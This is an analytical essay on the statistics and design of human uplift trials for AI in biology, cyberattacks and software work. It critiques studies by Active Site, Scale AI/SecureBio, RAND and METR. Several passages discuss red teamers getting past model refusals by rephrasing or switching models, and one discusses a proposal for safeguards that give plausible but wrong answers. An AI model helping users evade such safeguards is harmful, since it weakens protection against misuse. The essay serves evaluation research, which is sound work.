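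Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice, including mistakes that models from 2026 no longer make. This is a simpler explanation than either of those above, since even a well-informed user can get a wrong answer from an inadequate model. They also found that the 2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than the newer ones do. This supports the second explanation, because a practised user would presumably have written better prompts and received better advice from the same models.

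This also suggests that how much familiarity matters depends on the model. If newer models can give useful answers to a novice's poorly worded questions, practice at writing prompts should make less difference than it did in 2025. Experience could still matter, because users have to decide what to ask, when to ask it and whether to believe the answer.

### Righetti's lessons and the case for a repeat

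Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in an article for METR that trials like this measure a model's maximum capability combined with participants' ability to use it, and that many participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well. A trial could therefore underestimate what a model can do in the real world, especially once other people have had months to build tools around it. But he thinks more data will be needed to know whether uploading the missing images would have helped.

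Righetti still considers the result very informative, because it suggests that the risk was lower than most experts had inferred from test scores. When Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of the original 77 forecasters again after the trial, 26 had lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 30 had left it unchanged and nine had raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change was partly justified, because the trial showed that the practical work is harder for novices than most people had expected, with or without AI. The trial gave forecasters much less reason to lower their estimates of what a practised user could do with these models, if any did so.

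Four new frontier models came out during the trial, so he also proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that companies use before each release. He limits this proposal to releases that companies can partly reverse, for example by tightening a model's safeguards later. He wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, which are harder to design, and companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are urgently needed.

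He thinks too few people have the skills to run trials like this one, particularly on the operational side, and he doesn't see money as the main obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, similar to some leading biology benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year of dedicated work. One open problem he lists is how to get novices to learn to use new models well.

Active Site has said it intends to repeat the study, but no follow-up trial appears to have been published by early December 2026. After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of people with access to models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues think that trials with more advanced models could find greater uplift. Their evidence is how newer models respond to the kinds of questions novices asked, so it deserves more weight than the forecasts in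 judging whether the advice has improved, but it can't show how many people would succeed in the laboratory with that advice.

If a repeat of the trial found a larger effect, the increase could come from better models, better users or both, because people recruited in 2026 or 2027 will probably have had more practice with chatbots than those recruited in 2025. If the companies still made the 2025 models available, a repeat could randomly assign some participants to those models and others to current ones. The difference between the two groups would measure how much the models had improved for users with the same amount of practice. Righetti notes that adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants.

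## Novices with several models: the Scale AI and SecureBio study

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues, most of them from SecureBio and the AI data and evaluation company Scale AI, reported that language models substantially helped novices who worked entirely at a computer. Models of the same generation had given no significant advantage in Active Site's laboratory. The participants in Zhang's study were new to biology, but some had experience testing language models. That experience may have raised the measured benefit, and it makes the study's best-known finding about safeguards hard to apply to other people.

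### Ten people answered most of the questions

The study used eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people from mostly non-technical backgrounds, such as English, film and psychology, answered the six sets of written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between doing a task with only the internet and doing one with both the internet and models. Another 47 people, with backgrounds in science or engineering and some programming experience, did the two sets of coding tasks. Most did a single task, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest task.

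In the model condition, participants could use o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several others, and check one model's answer against another's. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through the study.

Based on the planned number of participants per task, the group of ten would have given about 394 answers and the group of 47 about 60. The overall result therefore depends mainly on how ten people used chatbots.

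The researchers encouraged participants in the model condition to use the models, while Active Site left its participants free to ignore them. Nearly all of them used the models, so non-use can't have diluted the effect much. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both studies, concludes that AI is removing the cognitive obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. That is plausible, but the two studies also differed in how strongly they encouraged use and probably in how practised their participants were, so working in a laboratory rather than on a computer can't explain all of the difference in results.

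### What an odds ratio of 4.16 means

After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with models, a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. At 5% accuracy the odds are 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053, and at 17% they are 0.17 / 0.83 = 0.205. The second figure is 3.9 times the first, which is close to 4.16 given the rounding. To convert an odds ratio into a ratio of probabilities, we also need p0, the probability in the control condition:

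**ratio of probabilities = odds ratio / (1 − p0 + p0 × odds ratio)**

If p0, the accuracy without models, is 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 means participants with models were about 3.6 times as likely to be right. The interval for the 3.6 figure is 2.4 to 5.3, which corresponds to an accuracy with models of 12% to 27%.

The two ratios are fairly close here only because so few people succeeded without a model. In *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011) describe an arthritis drug trial in which 59% of patients improved on the drug and 26% on a placebo. The odds ratio was 4.0, but patients on the drug were only 2.2 times as likely to improve. They recommend reporting the ratio of probabilities instead of the odds ratio.

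This matters when comparing uplift studies. Active Site's pooled estimate of 1.42 is a ratio of probabilities, so the comparable figure here is about 3.6, not 4.16. The percentages matter too, because novices with models still got about five in six questions wrong.

The benefit of using models varied a lot between tasks. On a long virology task, participants with models scored slightly lower than those without (0.534 against 0.582, where 1 is a perfect score). Zhang and colleagues think this is because everyone received the key scientific paper, which left much less to search for. The largest gap was on a coding task about DNA fragments, where participants with models scored 0.778 and those without scored 0.167. Those scores match seven successes among nine people with models and one among six without. If those were the counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4%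 of the time, and one or two practised users could have widened it considerably.

Novices with models also outscored experts without them on three of the four question sets with expert scores. Some of that advantage may come from extra time, since novices had up to 90 minutes per question and experts had 15 to 30.

### New to biology but not to chatbots

Zhang and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The definition doesn't cover experience with AI, and they note that some people in both groups had worked on evaluating language models and on prompt engineering (writing effective instructions for them). They describe their participants as ranging from science students to "expert red teamers", a term AI companies use for people who try to make models misbehave, often by jailbreaking them.

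Zhang and colleagues thank Scale's own red team for its "countless hours" of work, and say that most people who did the written tasks were in-person staff paid by the hour. This suggests that several of the ten were professional testers of language models, but the researchers don't confirm this or give a number.

If people experienced with language models get more from them, the study overstates how much these models would have helped most people who are new to biology. Readers can't adjust for this because the paper doesn't report how many participants were experienced or how much each group gained.

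The bias is probably upward, but it could be small or even downward. People whose job is to find errors in models may be too ready to overrule a correct answer. Active Site's data on experience were too imprecise to settle the matter.

An experienced sample is useful for estimating what a skilled and determined user could do. It is a problem for the broader conclusion that people from "diverse non-expert backgrounds" can match experts with a model's help, because the ten participants had diverse degrees but may have been similar in how well they used chatbots. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that results from a relatively AI-literate group may not transfer to less experienced people, and recommends that researchers state which population their findings are meant to cover.

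"New to biology" described some participants only loosely. Participants reported their own backgrounds, and one who worked without a model wrote of relying on "past wet lab work".

### What alternating between conditions controls

When people work in both conditions, researchers can compare each person with themselves. A person's cleverness, patience and skill at searching the web are the same with or without a model, so they cancel out of the comparison. Medical researchers call a similar design a crossover trial. The design is useful in a study that relies on ten people because, according to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, a crossover trial can in theory match the precision of an ordinary trial while using half as many participants, or fewer.

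The design doesn't remove carry-over, the effect of one condition lasting into the next. A participant might ask a model on Monday to explain how scientists copy DNA, then use the explanation on Tuesday when she has only the internet. This would raise her score without a model and so lower the measured uplift. In a drug trial, researchers can wait for the drug to leave the body, but the researchers in this study couldn't make participants forget what they had learned.

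Strict alternation also makes carry-over hard to detect. After a participant's first task, every internet-only task immediately follows one done with models, which leaves almost no unaffected scores for comparison.

Carry-over of knowledge from the models probably changed the measured gain by only a few percentage points, because accuracy without models was so low. If, for example, that accuracy had been 3% instead of 5% without any carry-over, the gain would have been 14 points instead of 12. The odds ratio would have changed much more, from 3.9 to 6.6, which is another reason not to rely on it alone.

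Carry-over could also exaggerate the benefit. Someone who has just used a model may find web search tedious and give up sooner, and the rules let participants stop once they felt they were making no progress. Several people in the internet-only condition wrote that a model would have made the task much easier. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants' expectations may have biased the results, since everyone knows whether they have a chatbot.

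The design also gave everyone practice with the models, and after two months of using them on every second task, even a complete beginner would have become fairly experienced. If familiarity matters, the benefit of using them should have grown over those months, and the ten participants' scores could show whether it did. Zhang and colleagues report how scores changed within each task but not from the first weeks to the last. The arrival of Claude Opus 4 would complicate that comparison only slightly, since just 11% of participants used it.

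The coding group had little carry-over because most of its members did one task in one condition. But with only about 15 people per task, a chance imbalance in experience was quite likely.

### What the 89.6% counts

The study's abstract states that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards. A summary by Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, says that nearly 90% indicated "no meaningful barriers", and *From Protocol to Pipette* says that they "reported no difficulty". Only the wording in the paper's results section, that these participants gave "no indication of difficulty", matches what the researchers measured.

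After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph about how it had gone. The suggested questions asked where they had got stuck and when a model had been unhelpful, misleading or frustrating, but none mentioned refusals or safeguards. A language model then labelled the notes "jailbreak difficulty" if they described struggling with safety filters or refusals. The label applied to 10.4% of participants, and the 89.6% figure is the share who did not receive it.

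That remainder could include at least four kinds of people:

- those whom no model refused
- those who got past a refusal easily
- those who switched to another model after a refusal
- those who struggled with refusals and didn't write about it.

People often leave out problems that nobody asks them about. *How experiences become data* (Allen, Mushi and colleagues, 2013) studied this in two malaria treatment trials. In the South African trial, participants mentioned 23 health problems when staff asked a general question and another 20 when staff went through a checklist. In the Tanzanian trial, they mentioned six in response to the general question and only one more with the checklist. All the additional problems were mild, which suggests that people tend to mention serious ones without being prompted. Similarly, a novice who was completely blocked by model refusals would probably have said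 so, but one who lost 20 minutes to them might not have.

The total behind the percentage is also somewhat uncertain. The published shares for the model condition all fit a total of 77, but the study had only 57 participants, and not all of them used models. The most likely explanation is that the researchers counted each person once for every set of tasks they worked on. If so, the ten people who answered the written questions could account for most of the 77, and the finding may largely describe the experience of a few professional testers.

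The "LLM refusal" label also raises questions about the automated coding. It applied to 24.7% of the model condition and 22.1% of the internet-only condition, where participants had no model that could refuse them. The paper's list of definitions doesn't include this label. It may record cases where the model reading the notes declined to process them, or it may be unreliable. Either way, it isn't a usable measure of how often participants met refusals.

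When the researchers gave the long virology task to four models without a human user, two of them refused most or all of it. A participant who met the same refusals could have switched to a different model, which takes no jailbreaking skill. An attacker could realistically do the same, so the finding is relevant to the risk from all these models together, but it is much weaker evidence about the safeguards on any one of them.

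Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. Showing that would have required a third condition in which participants used models that didn't refuse. If those participants had scored no higher, the safeguards would have made no difference to these tasks. Participants did gain a great deal with the safeguards on, so refusals can't have blocked most of the help they needed.

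It is weak evidence about people who have never tested models. A red teamer may rephrase a refused question out of habit and not consider the refusal a difficulty, while a beginner may give up after the first one. Many of the tasks were also exam-style questions about laboratory problems, which models may answer more readily than an obviously harmful request. Participants in RAND's cyberattack trial did run into refusals.

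The study's software logged nearly every question participants typed, so the logs may already contain better evidence. Researchers could count the refusals, check whether participants responded by rephrasing the question, changing models or giving up, and compare experienced testers with everyone else.

The paper also suggests that plausible but wrong answers might deter misuse better than refusals, because users recognise a refusal and look for a way around it. The study didn't test this. If developers adopted the idea, measured uplift would be harder to interpret, because deliberately wrong answers, unlike refusals, would look like a lack of ability in the logs.

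### How far participants fell short of the models

Whether the models did better alone than the novices using them depended on the set of questions:

| Question set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 0.422 | 0.605 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) |
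| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 0.278 | 0.211 (best model), 0.107 (average model) |

On the first two sets, participants very likely got less help than the models could give. A participant who pasted each molecular biology question into a strong model and copied its answer could have scored nearly twice as high. But several features of the comparison make this estimate of the gap unreliable.

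One reason for the gap is the choice of model. The first two scores in the right-hand column appear to be those of the best model, which researchers could identify only after marking the answers. Participants did not know which model would score best and spread their questions over many. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most popular, received about a third of their messages. The gap would be smaller if participants were compared with the average model.

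The models and participants may also have been given different question formats. The paper lists LAB-Bench as a test with one right answer per question, but describes testing the models by having them pick every correct statement from a list of four to ten. If the models got that harder format on LAB-Bench and the participants didn't, the true gap is larger than the table shows. Each model also answered from a plain prompt with no worked examples, while participants could spend up to 90 minutes on a question. A more careful setup might have raised the models' scores further.

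On the long virology task, the researchers scored every refusal as zero. Suppose two models score 0.6 and two refuse everything. The four models then average 0.3, and participants working with AI, who scored 0.534, seem to clearly outperform them, although both models that answered did better. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to disclose how far refusals affected a test, for example by giving the number of questions refused. Zhang and colleagues don't give this number, and they mention that refusals also occurred on other sets.

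In that task, the participants also received the key paper, while the models had to find it online. The participants' instructions accidentally left out a section worth three of the ten marking criteria for the last part, so the researchers marked their answers on the other seven.

The exception on Humanity's Last Exam gives limited support to Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that people add particular value on open-ended questions. The study used only 18 questions from this set, so the participants' score of 0.278 is equivalent to five correct answers and the best model's score to just under four. The researchers also stopped collecting data on this set early because some participants had found questions from it posted in full online.

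Even a perfectly measured gap wouldn't show where the help was lost. A participant can fail to get a good answer from the model (under-elicitation), or can get one and not use it. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, the success rate was 94.9% when the models worked alone, about 69% in their conversations with participants, and under 34.5% in the participants' final answers. The larger loss therefore came after the model had given a correct suggestion.

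The second kind of loss probably mattered even more for Zhang and colleagues' participants, since they could paste in the whole question and most of them asked directly for answers. According to the notes, 83.1% also checked a model's output at least once, and 51.9% were unsure which model to believe. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and suggest that participants trusted them too little. That may be right, but people probably also defer more on easy questions, where the models agree and are usually correct.

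Researchers could also use the logs to check how often the right answer appeared in a conversation before the participant submitted a wrong one. If this was common, better judgement about which answer to trust would have helped participants more than better prompts.

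## Refusals and skill levels in the RAND cyberattack trial

The Scale AI and SecureBio study reported that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty with safeguards, but it didn't ask them about refusals. In a trial on cyberattacks that RAND began in September 2025, half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse a request. Neither that figure nor the trial's comparisons between skill levels show how much refusals changed the result.

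### Three attack chains and 157 participants

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, to find out how much AI helps attackers who are not expert hackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted simulated attacks on computer systems. RAND arranged the work as three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete operation. Half of the participants could use leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI.

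RAND analysed novices separately from "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). Participants used the models as chatbots and had eight hours to work on the challenges.

Most uplift estimates were statistically insignificant. Nearly everyone failed the two harder chains, with or without AI, so a modest benefit would have been very hard to detect on those chains. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants.

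Aguirre and colleagues reasonably call this limited evidence that novices gain more. If the two tiers were the same size, each had about 39 people per arm, and the standard error of each gain could be as high as 11 points. The standard error of the 13-point difference between the gains could then be about 16 points, so chance could easily explain that difference.

The difference also depends on how we measure a gain, because people who mostly succeed without AI have little room to improve in percentage points. Suppose the completion rate rose from 20% to 38% for novices and from 90% to 95% for technical participants. The odds of finishing would then rise by nearly the same factor in both groups, about 2.5 for novices and 2.1 for technical participants.

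### What the refusal figures count

Of the participants who encountered refusals, 40% needed three or more follow-ups. This group was about 16 people, a fifth of everyone with AI access. Aguirre and colleagues say refusals made participants less efficient, which is very likely true of this group.

The earlier formula for refusals could estimate their effect on success, but it requires the share of necessary requests that the models refused. The share of people who met at least one refusal is a poor substitute because very different patterns of refusal can produce the same figure. If each participant sent 50 requests and the model refused 1.4% of them at random, about half the participants would meet a refusal. Half would also meet one if the model answered everything for half the participants and blocked the other half at a crucial step.

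The number of follow-ups is also hard to interpret, because people could make few or none either by getting an answer after rephrasing once or by giving up after the first refusal. If RAND counted both among the other 60%, that group includes the people whom refusals affected least and some of those they affected most.

### Why people who met refusals are a misleading comparison group

Comparing participants who met refusals with those who didn't can give a biased estimate of how much refusals hurt performance, because refusals happen after random assignment and depend partly on what participants do. People who ask more questions have more chances to be refused. People who get further into an attack chain probably ask for things that models are more likely to refuse, while someone who abandons the task after ten minutes may never meet a refusal.

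Suppose 80 people have AI access. Half are persistent, and 60% of them would finish if no model ever refused. Only 10% of the other half would. Meeting a refusal cuts anyone's chance of finishing by a fifth, and persistent people are much more likely to meet one:

| | Number who met a refusal | Share of them who finished | Number who met none | Share of them who finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent people | 32 | 48% | 8 | 60% |
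| Everyone else | 8 | 8% | 32 | 10% |
| All | 40 | 40% | 40 | 20% |

Refusals lowered the success rate of the whole group from 35% to 30%, but people who encountered refusals finished twice as often as people who didn't. A reader who looked only at the second comparison could wrongly conclude that refusals are harmless, or even that they motivate people.

The comparison could also be biased in the opposite direction and exaggerate the harm. Less skilled participants might ask for help more bluntly and be refused more often, while skilled ones might look up the sensitive details themselves.

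Adjusting for the number of questions each person asked wouldn't solve the problem, because refusals change that number. After a refusal, one participant might send five more messages to get an answer, while another might close the chatbot. Researchers also can't find a matching group in the control arm, because they can't tell who there would have met a refusal if given a model.

Comparing the two arms as assigned avoids these problems, but the result includes the effect of any refusals that occurred. To measure how much refusals reduced performance, RAND would have had to vary them at random, for example by assigning some treatment-arm participants to models that refused less.

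### Times that include only finishers

Aguirre and colleagues also report that, among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but they describe these results as statistically insignificant. The ratios would be hard to interpret even in a much larger trial, because access to AI can change who finishes.

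In a hypothetical trial with 100 novices in each arm, 20 in each would finish with or without AI, and AI cuts their time from six hours to two. Another 18 in the AI arm finish only because they have AI. If those 18 take five hours each, the average time among finishers with AI is (20 × 2 + 18 × 5) / 38 = 3.4 hours, and AI appears to make finishers only about 1.8 times as fast. If the 18 take one hour each, the average is 1.5 hours, and AI appears to make finishers 3.9 times as fast. In both cases, AI makes the 20 who would have finished anyway three times as fast.

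The true figure behind RAND's 2.2 could therefore be higher or lower. Comparing 2.2 with 1.4 is even riskier, because AI raised novices' completion rate more than technical participants' on the easiest chain, where most completions must have occurred. The average for novices with AI therefore probably includes more people who would have failed without it. The small net change among technical participants is only partly reassuring, since a gain of 5 percentage points could mean that 10% finished because of AI and 5% failed because it misled them.

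One solution is to include everyone and count people who didn't finish as having used the full eight hours. In the example where the extra finishers take five hours, average time falls from 7.6 hours without AI to 6.3 with it. This is a smaller effect than "1.8 times faster", but it compares RAND's randomly assigned groups. The average combines completion and speed, so researchers should also report completion rates.

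A similar problem may affect the finding that novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as "onboarding", in which AI gave people basic skills, motivation to continue, or both, instead of helping equally with every step. But if they calculated success on later questions only among people who reached them, the results could miss help that AI gave on those questions.

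For example, suppose 30 of 100 novices without AI answer the first question, and 15 of those answer the second. With AI, 18 of the same 30 would answer the second question. AI would also get 30 weaker novices past the first question, and 6 of them would answer the second. The success rate on the second question among people who reach it is then 50% without AI and 40% with it, although AI helped both groups. Counting people who never reached the question as having failed it avoids this problem, because the success rates are then 15% without AI and 24% with it.

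Onboarding is still a plausible explanation, but the 2025 models may also have been worse at the later steps or refused more often there. Counting refusals for each question would help separate these explanations.

### Technical skill is not skill with chatbots

Sorting participants into novices and technical participants makes the people in each tier more alike in technical skill, but they may still differ greatly in how well they use AI. The Amazon study's limits on scientific education may leave similar differences.

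If RAND assigned people to arms at random within each tier, these differences don't bias the measured gain in either tier, apart from chance. They do affect the comparison between tiers. Suppose familiarity with language models adds 10 points to a person's gain, and 80% of technical participants but only 30% of novices have it. Equally familiar novices would have gained 18 + 0.5 × 10 = 23 points, and the gap between tiers would have been 18 points instead of 13. If instead the novices were students who used chatbots constantly and the technical participants used them less, equal familiarity might make the gap smaller than 13 points. RAND's summary of the trial doesn't mention any measure of AI experience, any training in using the models or the rule for sorting people into tiers, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

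A novice might gain more from AI than a technical person because he had more to learn about hacking, or because he was better at getting help from a chatbot. The difference matters for the idea that AI levels out differences in skill. The first explanation suggests that AI is most useful to people with little technical knowledge, while the second suggests that technical people would catch up with practice at using chatbots.

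Other researchers have recorded the two kinds of experience separately. In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues asked people at registration about their experience with language models and tried to give the three experimental groups roughly equal proportions of people at each level. They applied their limits on scientific knowledge separately. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a 40-person trial of penetration testing, which is authorised hacking to find a system's weaknesses. The researchers paired people mainly by their experience of that work and secondarily by their experience with language models, then randomly gave one person in each pair access to AI. They also chose a model setup that could do authorised work without frequent safety interruptions, so refusals should have affected their result less than RAND's. However, twenty pairs are too few to estimate separate effects for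 experienced and inexperienced users unless the difference is very large.

### What five months do to the comparison

A model version can easily become unavailable before a five-month trial ends. The cybersecurity researcher who told Paskov and colleagues about a model's growing refusals also said that the team could no longer get the earlier version. The researcher warned that a three-month study could end up comparing "apples and oranges".

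An update does not necessarily invalidate the comparison between the arms. Paskov and colleagues point out that if a change reaches all participants in the same way, the trial still measures the effect of access to a changing system. The result is an average over versions and may not describe any one of them. The comparison works best when researchers test people from both arms throughout the trial. If they tested most of the treatment arm in September and most of the control arm in January, they would mix the effect of AI with anything else that changed between those months.

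The comparison between skill tiers is more vulnerable to changes in how often the models refuse. If most novices took part in the autumn and most technical participants in January, and the models began refusing more requests in December, novices would seem to benefit more from AI even if technical skill made no difference. Recording the date and model version for each session would let researchers check for this.

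RAND could avoid some of these problems by keeping the same list of models, but the list would then become outdated. AISI tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, measured by how long human experts would take. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 revised the estimate to every 4.7 months. At those rates, the length of the tasks that the best models could handle would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1 during a five-month trial. Sperisen and colleagues describe the models in RAND's trial as the frontier of August 2025, so its participants didn't benefit from most of that progress.

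By the time RAND published the trial in May 2026, newer systems had made its main result out of date. In a follow-up, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands on a computer by itself, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of cybersecurity and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

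That comparison doesn't isolate the improvement in the models. RAND's participants had to carry out a chatbot's suggestions themselves, while Claude Code acted directly, and a 2025 model might also have done better with such a tool. The researchers also saw one model save time by using progress that another had left on the target system, so some runs may not have started from scratch. These problems are reasons to doubt the exact times and costs, but they don't make it likely that the 2025 trial still describes what a novice can do.

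Models have since beaten much harder tests. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult simulated network AISI had built. If a novice can hand a whole attack to an agent, skill at asking a chatbot for each step should matter less than it did in RAND's trial. It could matter more whether the novice can install the agent and whether the agent refuses. Sperisen and colleagues expect installation to become less of an obstacle, partly because chatbots can explain the steps.

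## Developers who will not work without AI: METR's productivity experiments

By late 2025, METR was finding it harder to recruit programmers who would do even half of their work without AI, although RAND could still recruit people to attempt simulated cyberattacks without it. METR's first productivity experiment, in early 2025, found that AI slowed experienced developers down. The second began that August and probably missed many of the developers and tasks that AI helps most. METR considers the second experiment's results unreliable, even though it randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI.

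### Sixteen developers and their own tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour for work they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features.

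Each developer listed tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly marked each task "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". Developers completed 136 AI-allowed tasks and 110 AI-disallowed tasks. Everyone worked under both conditions, as did ten of the participants in the Scale AI and SecureBio study. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, but a developer can split the same work into more of them. METR avoided this weakness by fixing the tasks in advance.

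The developers mainly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues estimated this from the equation

**log(time taken) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast time without AI)**

where AI is 1 for tasks that allowed it and 0 for the others. A value of 0.174 for b corresponds to the 19% increase, because e^0.174 is 1.19. The forecast corrects for chance differences in difficulty. Tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, and without the correction they took 34% longer.

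Before starting, the developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their code extremely well. Developers lost more time on the kinds of task they had most experience with, and they accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned that the same tools might still help with small new projects or unfamiliar code.

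### What "AI allowed" measured

When a task allowed AI, developers could use as much or as little of it as they liked. The 19% slowdown is therefore an intention-to-treat effect, which measures the effect of allowing AI, however much developers used. The experiment randomly assigned tasks rather than developers.

Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings and found that the developer never prompted a model in 16.4% of the 44 usable recordings of AI-allowed tasks. If those tasks involved no AI at all and the rate held for every AI-allowed task, the complier formula would raise the slowdown from 19% to about 23%. That correction is probably too large, because developers used AI autocomplete, which suggests code as they type, on the vast majority of these tasks. The labellers also started with shorter recordings, so the rate for long tasks could differ.

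Developers choosing not to use AI can't explain the slowdown, since tasks done without it should take about the usual time. Developers were free to stop using AI when it slowed them down, but Becker and colleagues think they continued partly out of over-optimism, because they believed it was saving them time. Some may also have accepted slower work because it felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Several said the experiment itself had led them to overuse AI.

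Some developers here probably used AI on tasks where a better-informed user would not have. Optional use can therefore distort results through overuse, as well as by making a study understate what the tool can do for a skilled user when participants don't use it.

### Whether inexperience explains the slowdown

One could object that the developers didn't yet know how to use the tools. Of the 16, 93% had used language models before, most of them for tens to hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor. Someone who has asked ChatGPT hundreds of questions may still be a beginner at directing a model to edit a large project. METR gave all the developers a 30-minute introductory call that included basic Cursor training, and later sent some of them tips.

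Much of the evidence counts against the objection. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Excluding up to the first eight of each developer's AI-allowed tasks made little difference, so a brief adjustment period probably didn't cause the slowdown. Becker and colleagues also found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of Cursor use, including use before the study.

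Beyond 50 hours of Cursor use, tasks appeared to take about 25% less time with AI. That estimate came from a single developer, so the effect of experience can't be separated from anything else unusual about that person or project. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their earlier use and had in fact spent more than 100 hours with Cursor. This developer had been slower with AI, and adding their tasks to the group reduced the estimated saving to roughly zero.

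The data don't show how several hundred hours of practice would have changed the results. Becker and colleagues list experience among the factors with an unclear effect, and say much more of it could plausibly have produced a speedup. They also judged that participants used Cursor about as well as the research team did, but this is weak evidence because the team may not have been expert users either.

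One developer's mistake could change the result so much partly because the exit survey asked developers to recall their earlier hours with the software in broad ranges, such as 10 to 100. Usage records from the software would have been more reliable.

The most experienced AI users may also have avoided the study. Becker and colleagues noted that people who relied heavily on AI might not want to work without it on half their tasks. Nobody raised this concern during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that having to work without AI would probably stop them from joining another such study.

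### The second experiment

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., February 2026) reported that developers' unwillingness to work without AI had become a serious problem. In the new experiment, 57 developers supplied more than 800 tasks. Ten of them were from the original study, and the 47 new recruits came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. METR again let developers choose their tasks and then randomly decided which ones allowed AI.

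| | Estimated change in task time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither new estimate differs reliably from zero. The estimates for returning developers and new recruits differ by only about one standard error, which isn't good evidence that experience with AI, or with METR's procedure, increased the benefit.

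The change from +19% to −18% is harder to attribute to chance, since it is about 2.3 standard errors if we treat the two estimates as independent. But the ten developers who returned may differ from the six who didn't. Developers also had better tools than in early 2025, including agents such as Claude Code, and probably more practice with AI. Some may also have become slower at working without AI.

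METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it bases this mainly on conversations with them. It considers the experiment very weak evidence about the size of the increase.

The main reason is selection, both of developers and of tasks. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

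METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to do tedious work by hand. METR thinks developers' higher expectations of AI mainly caused the selection, but the tools improved and the pay fell between the same two studies, so the results can't show how much each change contributed.

### How a fair coin toss can miss most of the benefit

Suppose a group of developers has work that would take 100 hours without AI. They know fairly well where AI would help them most, and they keep that work out of the experiment:

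| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved | In the experiment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that participants submit | 60 | 57 | 5% | Yes |
| Tasks that participants hold back | 20 | 10 | 50% | No |
| Tasks of developers who decline to join | 20 | 12 | 40% | No |
| All work | 100 | 79 | 21% | |

The researchers toss a coin for each submitted task to decide whether the developer may use AI. Apart from chance, the tasks that allow AI are as difficult as the others, so the comparison correctly shows a saving of 5% on the submitted tasks. The saving on all the developers' work, however, is 21%.

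Recruiting more people like the participants would only make the 5% estimate more precise. If the participants submitted all their work, the estimate would rise to 16%, because their 80 hours of work would take 67 hours with AI. The researchers would also have to recruit the people who declined to get 21%.

The complier formula doesn't help either, because these developers and tasks never enter the trial, which therefore has no times for them in either condition.

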